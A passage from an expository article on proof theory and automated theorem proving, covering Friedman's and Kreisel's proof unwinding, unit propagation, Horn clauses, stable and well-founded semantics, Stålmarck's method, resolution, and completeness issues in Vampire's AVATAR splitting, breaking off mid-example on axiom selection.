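The proof works only for statements of this form. The example about a suitable m has the form "there is an m such that for every k", and intuitionistic arithmetic doesn't prove it. But the method applies to many systems besides arithmetic. Friedman used it for intuitionistic versions of type theory and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. In a later post, *classical over intuitionistic*, Friedman (1998) said that Gödel generally gets the credit for the result about arithmetic, and estimated that his own proof was about 0.01% as difficult.

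### What this means for Littlewood's theorem

In 2002 Kohlenbach pointed out that Littlewood's theorem, that π(x) − li(x) changes sign infinitely often, can take the form "for every m there is an n". For every m there are numbers n and k, with n > m, such that a calculation to k decimal places shows that π(n) is greater than li(n), and the same is true with "less" in place of "greater". A program can check each calculation, so by Friedman's result for set theory, Littlewood's theorem can be derived without excluded middle, and an enumerator for intuitionistic set theory will list it.

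A simplified example shows how a proof by cases on an unsettled statement can yield a definite number. Let x be "every k has property P" and y be "some n has property Q", where a program can check both properties. A proof of y from x shows, in classical logic, that there are numbers k and n such that if k has P, then n has Q. Friedman's result covers existence statements of this kind, so one can find a particular pair, k₀ and n₀. A proof of y from ¬x similarly gives a method for turning any k that lacks P into an n that has Q. The case split on x can then be replaced by a single calculation that checks whether k₀ has P. If it does, n₀ has Q, and if it doesn't, the method turns k₀ into a number that has Q.

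Kreisel wanted to extract information of this kind from many proofs, a project he called "unwinding". *Perspectives for proof unwinding by programming languages techniques* (2016) lists Littlewood's theorem, in 1951, as the earliest application. According to *Kreisel's 'shift of emphasis' and contemporary proof mining* (Kohlenbach, 2022), Kreisel first illustrated his method with a simpler theorem, that every bounded increasing sequence has a limit. No general method can compute the point after which such a sequence will stay within a given distance ε of its limit. But if the sequence lies between 0 and 1, then for any given function g, one can find a stage N such that the sequence rises by less than ε between N and N + g(N). To find it, one can start with N = 0 and, after each failure, move N to the end of the interval just tried. Each failure means the sequence has risen by at least ε over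 that interval, so there can be at most 1/ε failures.

Logicians disagree about how much Kreisel achieved with Littlewood's theorem. He claimed to have bounded the first change of sign by exponentials stacked three or four levels high. Feferman (1998), in *Kreisel's "unwinding" program*, found that the expected details of the arguments were "either problematic or simply missing". Urquhart (2006), in *Solovay's question about the Skewes bound*, quotes Feferman's earlier verdict that the work contains no explicit bounds "that one can point to". Stolzenberg (2006), in *reply to bob solovay*, said that Kreisel had only made intelligent remarks about how to find a bound, and that his own student Bill Hruschka had done it in a 1973 thesis. Hruschka's proof is constructive, but he did not calculate an explicit number. The method therefore shows that Littlewood's proof contains a bound, but the explicit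 bounds that number theorists use came from their own methods.

Another observation of Kreisel's, which Kohlenbach describes, would make the task easier today. Anyone extracting a bound can ignore the parts of a proof that only establish statements of the form "every k has P". Such a statement doesn't assert that any number exists, so only its truth matters. Robin's theorem puts the Riemann hypothesis in this form, and the hypothesis is now proved, so one could extract a bound from the dozen pages of Littlewood's proof that assume it and ignore the long proof of the hypothesis.

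Skewes's 1933 bound, which assumed the Riemann hypothesis, now holds without any assumption. This doesn't improve on what mathematicians already knew, because R. S. Lehman had lowered the bound to 1.65 × 10^1165 by 1966, according to *Skewes' problem*.

### Every instance but not the general statement

A gap much closer to Gödel's arises when a system proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, but never proves "P(n) for every n". Robinson arithmetic is a simple example. Two of its axioms say that x + 0 = x and that x plus the successor of y is the successor of x + y. They give 0 + 0 = 0, then 0 + 1 = 1, then 0 + 2 = 2, and a program can continue this way indefinitely. But Robinson arithmetic doesn't prove that 0 + n = n for every n.

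To see why, add two objects a and b to the ordinary numbers, each its own successor. Let anything plus a equal b, and anything plus b equal a. Adding an ordinary number to a or b leaves it unchanged. Both axioms about addition still hold, and one can define multiplication so that the remaining axioms hold too. But 0 + a is b, not a.

Peano arithmetic avoids this gap because it has induction. It proves that 0 + 0 = 0 and that if 0 + n = n, then 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1, so 0 + n = n for every n. But it has other gaps of the same kind, including Goodstein's theorem and G. If P(n) is "n does not code a derivation of G", Peano arithmetic proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, but not "P(n) for every n", which is equivalent to G. A fair enumerator therefore eventually lists each instance but never the general statement.

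The ω-rule closes this gap by allowing "P(n) for every n" to follow from the infinitely many premises P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. Robinson arithmetic with the ω-rule proves every truth about the ordinary numbers. The proof first moves any negations inward so that they apply only to equations, then works up from simple sentences to complicated ones. Robinson arithmetic settles every equation between particular numbers even without the ω-rule. If "some n has P" is true, it follows from a true instance, and if "every n has P" is true, all its instances are true and the ω-rule yields it.

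But no program can use the ω-rule. The proof that a fair enumerator reaches every theorem relied on each rule having finitely many premises, so that they are all eventually listed. The ω-rule has infinitely many premises, so they are never all on the list. A program needs only a rule with two premises, x → y and ¬x → y, to list y, but it would need the ω-rule to get G from the instances that F proves.

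## Which reasoning programs leave out case analysis, and why?

Uhlmann's claim does not hold for enumerators with full classical logic, but several common kinds of program reason only from statements they have already established, so they miss conclusions that require case analysis. Their designers usually accept this because case analysis takes a lot of computation. In propositional logic, a program could always check every combination of truth values, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations.

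### Unit propagation

A SAT solver is a program that tests whether some assignment of truth values makes a set of propositional statements all true. Its input is usually a set of clauses. A clause is one or more literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation.

*Introduction to SAT* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Rodríguez-Carbonell, 2011) describes unit propagation, the rule used for most of the routine steps. If all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining literal must be true. For example, once x is true, the clause ¬x ∨ y makes y true. If every literal in a clause becomes false, the program has found a contradiction.

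Unit propagation derives nothing from these four clauses:

- x ∨ y
- ¬x ∨ y
- x ∨ ¬y
- ¬x ∨ ¬y

The four clauses contradict each other, because every way to assign values to x and y makes one of them false. But each clause has two literals and neither variable has a value yet, so the rule never applies. A proof by cases on x finds the contradiction. If x is true, the clauses ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y give both y and ¬y. If x is false, the other two clauses also give both y and ¬y.

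SAT solvers therefore add case analysis. When unit propagation stops, the solver gives some variable a value and continues propagating. If that leads to a contradiction, it reverses its most recent choice. With the four clauses, it tries x and then ¬x, and both lead to contradictions. It has no choices left to reverse, so it reports that the clauses are contradictory. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues state that this procedure always ends with the right answer, though it may take very long. By contrast, Szeider notes in *NP-Completeness of Refutability by Literal-Once Resolution* that a program can recognise, in time proportional to the length of the input, the sets of clauses that unit propagation alone refutes.

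A program without case analysis can still prove some theorems that are usually proved by cases. For example, y follows from x → y and ¬x → y, which as clauses are ¬x ∨ y and x ∨ y. Unit propagation derives nothing from these two clauses alone. But a refutation prover asked to prove y adds ¬y, and unit propagation then derives ¬x from the first clause and x from the second, which is a contradiction. The prover doesn't have to assume anything about x, because ¬y lets it use both implications backwards.

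### Horn clauses

Unit propagation finds every contradiction if all the clauses are Horn clauses, which have at most one literal without a negation sign. The Horn clause ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c means "if a and b, then c". A Horn clause can also state a single fact, or rule out a combination, as ¬a ∨ ¬b rules out a and b both being true. But it can't have an "or" in its conclusion, so x ∨ y is not a Horn clause.

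Many rule-based systems consist of Horn clauses. Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues give the example of a simplified steam engine in *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*. The engine must shut down if it overheats or has a leak. It has a leak if a valve is closed and the engine loses pressure. Signal 1 indicates a closed valve, signal 2 a loss of pressure and signal 3 overheating. If signals 1 and 2 are on, the program lists those signals in round 1, the closed valve and the loss of pressure in round 2, the leak in round 3 and the shutdown in round 4.

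Unit propagation can find any contradiction among Horn clauses without case analysis. Suppose it finishes without finding one. Then the clauses don't contradict each other, because they all hold when every variable it derived is true and every other variable is false. Every clause "if a and b, then c" holds because if a and b are true, the program derived both and so derived c as well. Every clause "not both a and b" holds because otherwise the program would have found a contradiction. Henschen and Wos (1974), in *Unit refutations and Horn sets*, proved the corresponding result for first-order logic, that any contradictory set of Horn clauses has a refutation in which every step uses at least one clause with a single literal.

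Garg's *Horn and 2-SAT Satisfiability* describes a property that explains why Horn clauses need no case analysis. If two assignments satisfy a set of Horn clauses, so does the assignment that makes true only the variables that are true in both. Suppose the clauses imply neither of the variables a and b. Then one satisfying assignment makes a false and another makes b false. Combining them gives a satisfying assignment in which both are false, so the clauses don't imply "a or b" either. Horn clauses thus have a version of the disjunction property limited to variables. They can leave many variables unsettled, but if they imply "a or b", they also imply a or imply b.

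Some sets of clauses become Horn when their variables are renamed. The course page *Syntactic Refinements* mentions this as a special case in which a restricted form of resolution, a rule for combining clauses, still finds every contradiction. For example, if z stands for ¬y, the clauses x ∨ y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬y become x ∨ ¬z, ¬x ∨ ¬z and z, which are all Horn. This is why unit propagation could refute them. Renaming doesn't help with the four contradictory clauses above, since swapping x or y with its negation only changes their order.

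Programs can also process Horn clauses in linear time, with a method William Dowling and Jean Gallier published in 1984. One way to do this is to count, for each rule, the conditions the program has yet to derive. When the count reaches zero, the program adds the rule's conclusion to its list of derived facts. It handles each occurrence of a variable only once.

### Logic programs with "not"

In logic programming, a programmer writes rules like those for the steam engine, and the system treats as false whatever it can't derive. Without signal 3, for example, the engine is not overheating. Many programs also use this kind of "not" in the conditions of rules, and then case analysis can matter again:

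- p if not q
- q if not p
- r if p
- r if q

In classical logic, "p if not q" is equivalent to "p or q", so r can be proved by cases if it follows from p and also from q. Logic programming has two main ways of interpreting such rules, and they give different results for r.

A stable model is a set of statements that the program reproduces when one takes the set as given. To test a set, one deletes every rule with a condition "not a" where a is in the set, then deletes the remaining "not" conditions, and checks whether the statements that follow from the rules that are left are exactly those in the set.

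| Set to test | Rules left | What they yield | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | p; q; r if p; r if q | p, q, r | No |
| p, r | p; r if p; r if q | p, r | Yes |
| q, r | q; r if p; r if q | q, r | Yes |
| p, q, r | r if p; r if q | Nothing | No |

The other four possible sets are not stable models either, which leaves two stable models. Both contain r, so a system that accepts whatever is true in every stable model accepts r.

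The well-founded semantics instead makes each statement true, false or undefined. Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf set it out in *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs* (1991). One way to compute it starts with an empty list of true statements and an empty list of false ones. To extend the true list, the program allows a condition "not a" only if a is on the false list. Here that blocks both "p if not q" and "q if not p", so nothing becomes true. To extend the false list, the program allows "not a" unless a is on the true list, and adds any statement that it still can't derive. It can now derive p, q and r, so nothing becomes false. Neither list has changed, so the computation stops with all three statements undefined. The method never considers p and q as alternatives, so it can't derive r, which holds either way.

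The well-founded semantics takes much less time to compute. Lonc and Truszczyński write in *On the problem of computing the well-founded semantics* that Van Gelder's method takes time at most proportional to the number of different statements times the length of the program, because each pass through the rules takes linear time and every pass but the last adds at least one statement to the false list. For programs like the one above, whose rules each have at most one condition without "not", they found a faster method, which takes linear time if the program is long enough relative to its number of statements.

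Computing stable models is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for SAT and thousands of other problems. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. A program with 50 copies of the four rules, each with different names, has 2⁵⁰ stable models, about a quadrillion. The well-founded method still stops after one round. A clever solver would not list all the stable models of such an easy program, but in some programs the choices interact and no such shortcut is apparent.

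The two approaches also work together, because whatever is true in the well-founded semantics is true in every stable model. A solver can first compute the well-founded semantics, which takes less computation, and then search only among the statements it leaves undefined. Lonc and Truszczyński mention smodels, a system that computes stable models and uses the well-founded semantics to look ahead.

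Another reason to prefer the well-founded semantics, besides speed, is that it always gives an answer. The rule "p if not p" has no stable model, but the well-founded semantics makes p undefined. Baumgartner, in *The Well-Founded Model*, uses a game in which a position is winning if a player can move from it to one that is not winning. The only move from position c is to d, which has no moves, so c is winning. The only move from a is to b, and the only move from b is back to a. One stable model makes a winning and b not, and the other reverses this. The well-founded semantics leaves both undefined, which describes the game better, since play goes back and forth forever and neither player can force a win. A system that reasoned by cases over the stable models would conclude that a or b is winning, which is false of the game.

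### Stålmarck's method

A designer can also allow a limited amount of case analysis. Gunnar Stålmarck, a Swedish logician, invented such a method for propositional logic in the mid-1980s. It grew out of a failed attempt to prove that P = NP, which would imply a fast general method for SAT. The company Prover Technology built its products on Stålmarck's method, and customers used them in railways, avionics and nuclear power. *Stålmarck's Method versus Resolution* (Nordström, 2001) formally describes the method's full proof system and analyses how much computation it requires.

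To prove a formula, the program assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction. It first gives a name to every compound part of the formula, and then applies simple propagation rules such as these:

- If "a and b" is true, then a is true and b is true.
- If a is false, then "a and b" is false.
- If a and b have the same value, then "a and b" has that value too.
- If a and b have opposite values, then "a and b" is false.

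The last two rules work even if the values of a and b are unknown. The program therefore records which parts of the formula have equal or opposite values, as well as which are true or false. This lets it draw some conclusions that would otherwise require case analysis.

When the simple rules yield nothing more, the program uses the dilemma rule. It chooses a part of the formula, assumes that part is true and propagates the consequences. Then it goes back, assumes the same part is false and propagates again. It keeps only the conclusions that appear in both branches. If one branch ends in a contradiction, it keeps everything from the other.

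With x → y and ¬x → y as given, the simple rules find nothing, and the dilemma rule on x gives this:

| Statement | Assuming x | Assuming ¬x | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | true | false | nothing |
| y | true | true | y is true |

The program has established y without settling x, and it now continues from a single list of conclusions. A SAT solver that explores both branches to the end may repeat much of the same work in each, and merging the branches avoids this repetition.

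The program applies the dilemma rule to each part of the formula in turn, and repeats this until a full round produces nothing new. If it still has no proof, it starts again with two nested assumptions, running the entire procedure inside each branch. It then allows three nested assumptions, and so on.

The hardness degree of a theorem is the smallest nesting depth needed to prove it. Proof by cases has degree 0 when stated as the single formula (x → y) → ((¬x → y) → y). If the formula is assumed false, y is false, and the simple rules then give both x and ¬x, just as unit propagation did. The four contradictory clauses have degree 1, because the simple rules derive nothing from them and a single dilemma on x refutes them.

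A theorem and its converse can have different degrees. Nordström shows that (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ z) → x ∨ (y ∧ z) has degree 0, but its converse has degree 1. If the converse is false, x ∨ (y ∧ z) is true and (x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ z) is false. Neither a true "or" nor a false "and" determines the value of either side, so propagation stops. Assuming x then leads to a contradiction, and so does assuming ¬x.

The degree also depends on which assumptions the program may make. In another of his examples, a formula about whether x and y have the same value has degree 1 if the program may assume "x and y are equivalent", but degree 2 if it may make assumptions only about single variables.

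### What each level of nesting costs

Nordström derives an upper bound on the running time at each depth for the version of the method that commercial tools use. If the formula has s parts, the simple rules alone take time proportional to s. With one assumption at a time, a round tries up to s parts, and every round except the last makes some progress, so there are at most about s rounds. Multiplying these gives a bound of s³. Each further level of nesting multiplies the bound by s². The last column shows the running times these bounds would give for 1,000 parts at a billion steps per second, ignoring constant factors.

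| Nested assumptions | Bound on time | With 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | a millionth of a second |
| 1 | s³ | 1 second |
| 2 | s⁵ | about 12 days |
| 3 | s⁷ | about 32,000 years |

These are worst cases, and a program may finish much sooner. Nordström reports that many formulas from industrial verification have degree 0 or 1, so the method can prove them even if they are very large. If a designer stops at one assumption, the program always finishes in reasonable time on such inputs, but it misses every theorem of degree 2 or more.

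No fixed limit on degree lets the method prove every theorem. The pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes, gives a propositional theorem for each n, and the degree of these theorems grows without bound. Without a limit the method is complete, because a formula with n variables has degree at most n. But any proof of a theorem of degree h in this system has at least 2^(h/2) steps, so a better search order can't avoid long proofs for theorems of high degree.

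Random formulas are also hard for the method. Nordström considered formulas made of random three-literal clauses, with a fixed number of clauses per variable high enough to make them contradictory. He showed that the degree of these formulas almost certainly grows in proportion to the number of variables.

Leonov and Davis (2025), in *Two Strategies to Improve the Stålmarck Procedure*, tested a new implementation on 1,000 random formulas of this type, each with only 50 variables and 218 clauses. With a limit of 30 minutes per formula, the basic version solved 503. Splitting cases on the most frequent variables and reordering the simple rules raised this to 864. They say that the program still can't compete with modern SAT solvers. Their account of the dilemma rule leaves out the merging of the two branches, so the results may be better evidence about how to choose cases than about Stålmarck's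 full method.

Merging becomes harder in first-order logic. One branch might derive "everything is F" and the other only F(a). The branches then share no formula, even though F(a) follows in both. The thesis *Stålmarck's Method for Automated Theorem Proving in First Order Logic* handles this by looking for pairs of formulas, one from each branch, that become identical when suitable terms replace their variables. It includes a proof that the extended rules are sound and a prototype that implements parts of the method.

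## Are full first-order provers as complete as claimed?

Provers such as Vampire accept any first-order clauses, not just Horn clauses, and can reason by cases on any statement. Their designers usually claim refutational completeness, the guarantee that the prover will derive a contradiction from any contradictory input. The claim is correct for the main sets of rules these provers use. But a working prover must also choose which clauses to use next, which to delete and when to give up, and some of these choices can lose a proof that the rules allow.

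### Resolution

Most of these provers build on resolution, which J. Alan Robinson introduced in 1965. The rule is:

from x ∨ C and ¬x ∨ D, infer C ∨ D.

Here C and D are the other literals, if any, of the two clauses. If x is true, D must hold, and if x is false, C must hold, so C ∨ D holds in both cases. The rule does this proof by cases in one step, and neither x nor ¬x has to be on the prover's list.

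Unit propagation needed ¬y to use ¬x ∨ y and x ∨ y, but resolution combines them directly into y ∨ y, which is y. Resolution also refutes the four contradictory clauses from the previous section. The clauses x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ y give y, the clauses x ∨ ¬y and ¬x ∨ ¬y give ¬y, and y and ¬y give the empty clause. The empty clause has no literals, so it cannot be true, and deriving it proves that the input is contradictory.

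Resolution refutes every contradictory set of propositional clauses. One proof removes the variables one at a time, using a method Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published in 1960. We first discard any clause that contains both a variable and its negation, since it is always true. Then we pick a variable x, resolve every clause x ∨ C with every clause ¬x ∨ D, and discard all the clauses that contain x or ¬x. Suppose some assignment satisfies the remaining clauses. If it makes every C true, we make x false. If it makes some C false, then every D must be true, because the assignment satisfies C ∨ D for that C and each D, so we make x true. Either way, the original clauses are also satisfied. So if the original clauses are contradictory, the remaining ones are too, and once all the variables are gone, the empty clause must be left.

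In first-order clauses, x, y and z stand for arbitrary objects, and the prover can substitute terms for them. To resolve p(x) with ¬p(a), it substitutes a for x. Robinson's rule uses the most general substitution that works, so one step covers infinitely many particular cases. The prover also needs a way to merge literals within a clause. For example, p(x) ∨ p(y) and ¬p(u) ∨ ¬p(v) contradict each other, but resolving on one literal from each clause always leaves a clause with two literals. If the prover first merges p(x) and p(y) into p(x), and merges the negated literals in the same way, it can derive the contradiction in one resolution step. This merging is called factoring, and a program without it would miss some proofs even if its search were fair.

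With factoring, resolution is complete for first-order clauses too. By Herbrand's theorem, any contradictory set of clauses has a finite contradictory set of variable-free instances. The propositional argument shows that resolution can refute those instances, and each step of that refutation corresponds to a step on the original clauses.

### Saturation and deletion

*Induction and Skolemization in saturation theorem proving* (2021) describes how most leading provers work. The prover turns the axioms and the negated conjecture into clauses and applies its rules until it derives the empty clause or can derive nothing new. *New Implementation Framework for Saturation-Based Reasoning* (2008) lists three possible outcomes:

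- The prover derives the empty clause, so the input is contradictory and the conjecture is proved.
- The prover finishes without the empty clause, so the input is consistent, provided that the rules are complete.
- The prover runs out of time or memory, which settles nothing.

The list of clauses grows quickly, so provers delete clauses they don't need. For example, once p(x) is on the list, p(a) ∨ r adds nothing. A clause is redundant if each of its instances follows from smaller clauses on the list, according to some fixed ordering by size. Without the size condition, two equivalent clauses could each justify deleting the other, and the prover would lose both. With a suitable ordering, deleting redundant clauses never makes a contradictory set consistent, and a redundant clause stays redundant when the prover adds new clauses or deletes other redundant ones.

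The clause x ∨ ¬x is always redundant, because it is true whatever else is on the list. A saturation prover therefore deletes every instance of excluded middle it finds. This doesn't lose any proofs by cases, because the resolution rule already does that reasoning.

A set of clauses is saturated if every inference from its members is redundant, for instance because the conclusion is already in the set. A calculus is refutationally complete if every contradictory saturated set contains the empty clause. With such a calculus, a fair run on contradictory clauses therefore derives the empty clause after finitely many steps. Resolution and superposition, the corresponding set of rules for equations, are both refutationally complete.

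The completeness guarantee assumes unlimited time and memory, and it covers only what follows from the prover's axioms. It doesn't extend to provers that build in the ordinary whole numbers with addition and also allow arbitrary predicates, because no program can list all the valid formulas of that combination.

Saturation may never end if the conjecture doesn't follow from the axioms. *The Vampire Diary* (2025) describes a separate mode of Vampire for this case, which uses a SAT solver to look for a finite structure in which the axioms are true and the conjecture is false. The mode can't help when all the counterexamples are infinite. For example, the two axioms about successors in the first section are true only in infinite structures, so no finite structure can show that "nothing is its own successor" doesn't follow from them.

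### AVATAR

Clauses that hold without any assumptions have the advantage that the prover never has to go back and undo a choice, but they tend to become long. Consider these three clauses:

- p(x) ∨ q(y, b)
- ¬p(a)
- ¬q(z, z)

Resolution puts a for x and derives q(y, b) from the first two. It then puts b for y and z and derives the empty clause. In *Formalizing Splitting in Isabelle/HOL* (2025), Bergeron, Krasnopol and Tourret point out that these two steps are independent, yet the second uses the output of the first. In a larger problem where p(x) can develop into ten clauses and q(y, b) into ten others, a prover that keeps them together may have to process 100 combinations instead of 20 separate clauses.

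Splitting handles the two parts of a clause C ∨ D separately. *Program Synthesis in Saturation* (2024) states that if C and D share no variables, a set of clauses containing C ∨ D is contradictory exactly when it is contradictory both with C in place of C ∨ D and with D in its place. The condition on variables is necessary because, for example, "every number is even or odd" is true, but it doesn't follow that either every number is even or every number is odd.

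Andrei Voronkov, one of Vampire's developers, published a method called AVATAR in 2014 that uses a SAT solver to manage the splits. The prover gives each part a label, here v₀ for p(x) and v₁ for q(y, b). The solver chooses which labels to make true, and the prover works only with clauses whose labels are currently true.

| Solver's choice | What the prover derives | New clause for the solver |
|---|---|---|
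| none yet | the split into "p(x) if v₀" and "q(y, b) if v₁" | v₀ ∨ v₁ |
| v₀ true, v₁ false | a contradiction if v₀, using ¬p(a) | ¬v₀ |
| v₀ false, v₁ true | a contradiction if v₁, using ¬q(z, z) | ¬v₁ |
| none possible | the input is contradictory | |

Each labelled clause includes the assumption it depends on, so the prover can keep the clause when the solver changes its choice. The theorems beginning "x →" that the deduction theorem produces include their assumptions in the same way. On a purely propositional problem, AVATAR behaves like an ordinary SAT solver.

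Splitting can also let a prover stop when it would otherwise run forever. For example, suppose a prover has the clauses p(x) ∨ q(a) and ¬q(y) ∨ q(f(y)), and uses the second only by resolving away ¬q(y). Without splitting, it derives p(x) ∨ q(f(a)), then p(x) ∨ q(f(f(a))), and so on. With splitting, the solver can choose p(x), which leaves nothing to derive, so the prover reports that the clauses are consistent.

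Voronkov reported that Vampire with AVATAR solved 421 problems that no prover had solved before, all from TPTP, a standard library of test problems for theorem provers. Existing complete provers could have found the proofs among these solutions with enough time and memory, so for those problems the improvement was in the search. AVATAR remains part of Vampire, and *The Vampire Diary* also describes a version that passes some arithmetic subproblems to an arithmetic solver.

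AVATAR was introduced without a proof of completeness. In *A Unifying Splitting Framework* (2021), Ebner, Blanchette and Tourret showed that adding splitting to a complete calculus leaves it complete. They published a fuller account in 2023 as *Unifying Splitting*. A prover that follows a SAT solver only has to saturate the clauses for one combination of labels that the solver's choices approach in the long run. Such a combination always exists, even if there are infinitely many labels and the solver keeps changing its choices. It can be constructed by fixing the labels one at a time, each time picking a value that infinitely many of the solver's remaining choices share.

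They also found that two other features of AVATAR can lose proofs.

### A clause that stays locked forever

A clause may be redundant only while certain labels are true. If the solver has made v true and "p(x) if v" is on the list, the prover doesn't need p(a) for now. Because the prover may later refute v, AVATAR locks the clause instead of deleting it, setting it aside until the solver drops the labels that made it redundant.

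This can go wrong if a new reason for the lock always arrives before the old one disappears. Ebner and colleagues give an example with seven clauses:

- r(x, y)
- ¬r(x, y) ∨ ¬r(x, z) ∨ q(x) ∨ p(x)
- ¬p(c)
- ¬q(c)
- ¬t(x) ∨ ¬s(x) ∨ ¬r(x, y) ∨ q(y)
- t(a)
- ¬t(x) ∨ t(f(x))

The first four clauses already contradict each other. They imply that everything is q or p, but c is neither. The prover needs to derive q(x) ∨ p(x) and combine it with ¬p(c) and ¬q(c). The three clauses containing t only lead to irrelevant inferences.

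The prover derives ¬s(a) ∨ ¬r(a, y) ∨ q(y) from t(a) and the fifth clause. Since ¬s(a) shares no variables with the rest, the prover splits the clause. The part ¬r(a, y) ∨ q(y) gets the label v₀, which the solver makes true. Since r holds for every pair, the prover derives "q(y) if v₀". It also derives q(x) ∨ p(x), the clause it needs. But while v₀ is true, q holds for everything, so q(x) ∨ p(x) is redundant and the prover locks it.

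Meanwhile t(f(a)) has led to a similar split, with a label v₁ and the clause "q(y) if v₁". The prover only now combines "q(y) if v₀" with ¬q(c) and refutes v₀. The solver drops v₀, accepts ¬s(a) instead and relies on v₁. This releases q(x) ∨ p(x), but "q(y) if v₁" also makes it redundant, so the prover immediately locks it again. The same happens with v₂, v₃ and so on, so the prover refutes every label in turn but never uses the one clause that would finish the proof. In the long run all these labels are false, and then nothing makes q(x) ∨ p(x) redundant.

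Ebner and colleagues say that Vampire would not behave this way on these clauses, because it would lock the distracting clauses as well. To avoid this, they constructed a more complicated example in which the solver alternates between two parts of a split, q₁(x) and q₂(y). The prover needs one clause to refute q₁ and another to refute q₂, but each clause is locked whenever the solver chooses the part it would refute. They say this could happen in Vampire if its SAT solver made the right sequence of choices, and that it is difficult to rule out.

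### Why choosing the oldest clause is not enough

Saturation provers usually keep one set of waiting clauses and another of used clauses. They repeatedly pick a waiting clause, combine it with all the used ones and move it to the used set. As in the first section, a prover without splitting stays fair if it regularly picks the oldest waiting clause, even if it picks the others by some rule of thumb.

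AVATAR sets aside a clause in use when the solver drops its label, and returns it to the waiting clauses when the solver restores the label. Two clauses could therefore each come into use infinitely often but never at the same time.

Ebner and colleagues' example uses these four clauses:

- ¬p(x) ∨ p(f(x)) ∨ q(x)
- p(a)
- ¬p(x) ∨ q(f(x))
- ¬q(x)

The third clause and p(a) give q(f(a)), which contradicts ¬q(x), so the proof takes two steps. The prover has two copies of each of the four clauses, one labeled A and the other B, and the solver must make at least one of these labels true.

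Suppose the solver switches to copy A. The prover first picks the oldest waiting clause, ¬p(x) ∨ p(f(x)) ∨ q(x), by age, and then the most recent fact, say p(f(f(a))), by rule of thumb. From these it derives p(f(f(f(a)))) ∨ q(f(f(a))) and splits it. The solver's current choice makes neither part true, so the solver has to choose again and switches to copy B, where the same thing happens and it switches back. If the solver has made the label of a part such as q(f(f(a))) true, the prover instead picks that part and ¬q(x) and refutes the label, which also causes a switch.

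On every visit the prover picks the oldest clause, as the usual condition requires, but ¬p(x) ∨ q(f(x)) is always a few places behind it and never gets picked. Ebner and colleagues believe this example can't occur in Vampire, which alternates in a fixed ratio between the oldest clause and the lightest, roughly the one with the fewest symbols. The example requires a prover that keeps choosing long new clauses while short old ones are available.

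### Conditions that restore completeness

Ebner and colleagues proved that a prover of this kind is complete if it starts from finitely many clauses and meets several conditions:

- It picks clauses according to two orderings, one of which may depend on age, and it follows the age-dependent one infinitely often. In each ordering, only finitely many clauses can come ahead of any given clause or level with it.
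- Finitely many clauses lead to only finitely many new clauses and labels, apart from different combinations of labels on the same clause. A similar limit applies to simplifying clauses.
- The prover never postpones forever a choice of labels that the solver needs to revise, and never stops picking clauses while some are waiting.
- If it locks and releases a clause infinitely often, the clause must really be redundant for the combination of labels that the solver approaches.

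Always choosing the newest fact fails the first condition, but choosing the one with the fewest symbols satisfies it, because a finite vocabulary yields only finitely many clauses of a given size if we ignore the names of variables.

The proof has two cases. If the prover picks clauses further and further down one of the orderings, then whenever it gets far enough, it must already have used every earlier clause whose labels are true, including both premises of any particular inference. If it never gets past some point, it picks only finitely many different clauses, which produce only finitely many labels. The solver therefore changes its choice only finitely often, and after the last change the prover works like an ordinary fair prover.

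The condition on locks is hard to check directly because it refers to an infinite run. A simple way to meet it is to limit how many times the prover may lock any one clause. A reviewer of the paper suggested switching off all splitting after a fixed time. Ebner and colleagues conclude that AVATAR as Vampire implements it is complete if locks are suitably restricted.

The prover SPASS uses an older method called labeled splitting. Ebner and colleagues give an example in which this method also misses a proof if the prover alternates between choosing the oldest clause and choosing any clause. The method is complete under the original fairness condition of its designers, Fietzke and Weidenbach.

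### What Isabelle has checked

Bergeron and colleagues formalized the first part of this theory in Isabelle/HOL, a system for writing proofs that a computer checks. Their development of about 8,500 lines covers labelled clauses, the splitting rule and the proof that splitting preserves completeness, including the version in which the prover saturates the clauses for only one combination of labels.

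They applied it to Lightweight AVATAR, a simpler method from the prover Zipperposition, with resolution as the underlying calculus. Lightweight AVATAR introduces a new label v and replaces C ∨ D with "C if v" and "D if not v", so the proof splits into cases on whether v is true.

The formalization leaves out locking, the ages of clauses and the SAT solver's choice of labels. Both counterexamples depend on these features, so Isabelle has not checked the conditions that repair AVATAR. *A Modular Splitting Framework for Saturation Theorem Proving*, a February 2026 description of the development, still covers only the simplest form of splitting.

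The work uncovered errors in the published proofs. Two optional rules, Collect and Trim, had incorrect conditions. Collect discards clauses whose combination of labels is impossible, and Trim removes labels that must be true anyway. The condition for Collect used the wrong notion of consequence, so the proof that the rule may safely delete clauses did not go through. The condition for Trim did not ensure that the new clause had fewer labels than the old one. The published soundness proofs for both rules were also slightly flawed, and the one for Trim skipped a case. Bergeron and colleagues corrected the conditions and the proofs, and the main theorem about splitting still held. One step that takes two lines in the paper took about 500 lines in Isabelle.

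Earlier projects had formalized the completeness of resolution and superposition. In 2019 Anders Schlichtkrull, Jasmin Blanchette and Dmitriy Traytel presented a working resolution prover whose correctness Isabelle had checked.

### Strategies that give up completeness

Developers also give up completeness deliberately. One of Vampire's strategies estimates which waiting clauses the prover won't reach before time runs out and deletes them. This leaves fewer clauses to handle, but a deleted clause may have been needed for the proof. Some of Vampire's rules for choosing which literal of a clause to resolve on are also incomplete. Its developers keep them because Vampire uses them to solve problems that it doesn't solve in the time allowed with the complete rules.

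Another common shortcut is to leave out axioms. A question about a large mathematical library may come with tens of thousands of axioms, of which the proof needs only a few. Kryštof Hoder and Voronkov's SInE method starts with the set of symbols in the conjecture. It picks each axiom whose rarest symbol is in the set, adds the symbols of those axioms to the set, and repeats.

SInE can leave out an axiom that the proof needs. Suppose the conjecture is r(c) and the axioms are:

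- u(x)
- u(x) → r(x)
- r(x) → m(x)
- r(x) → n(x)

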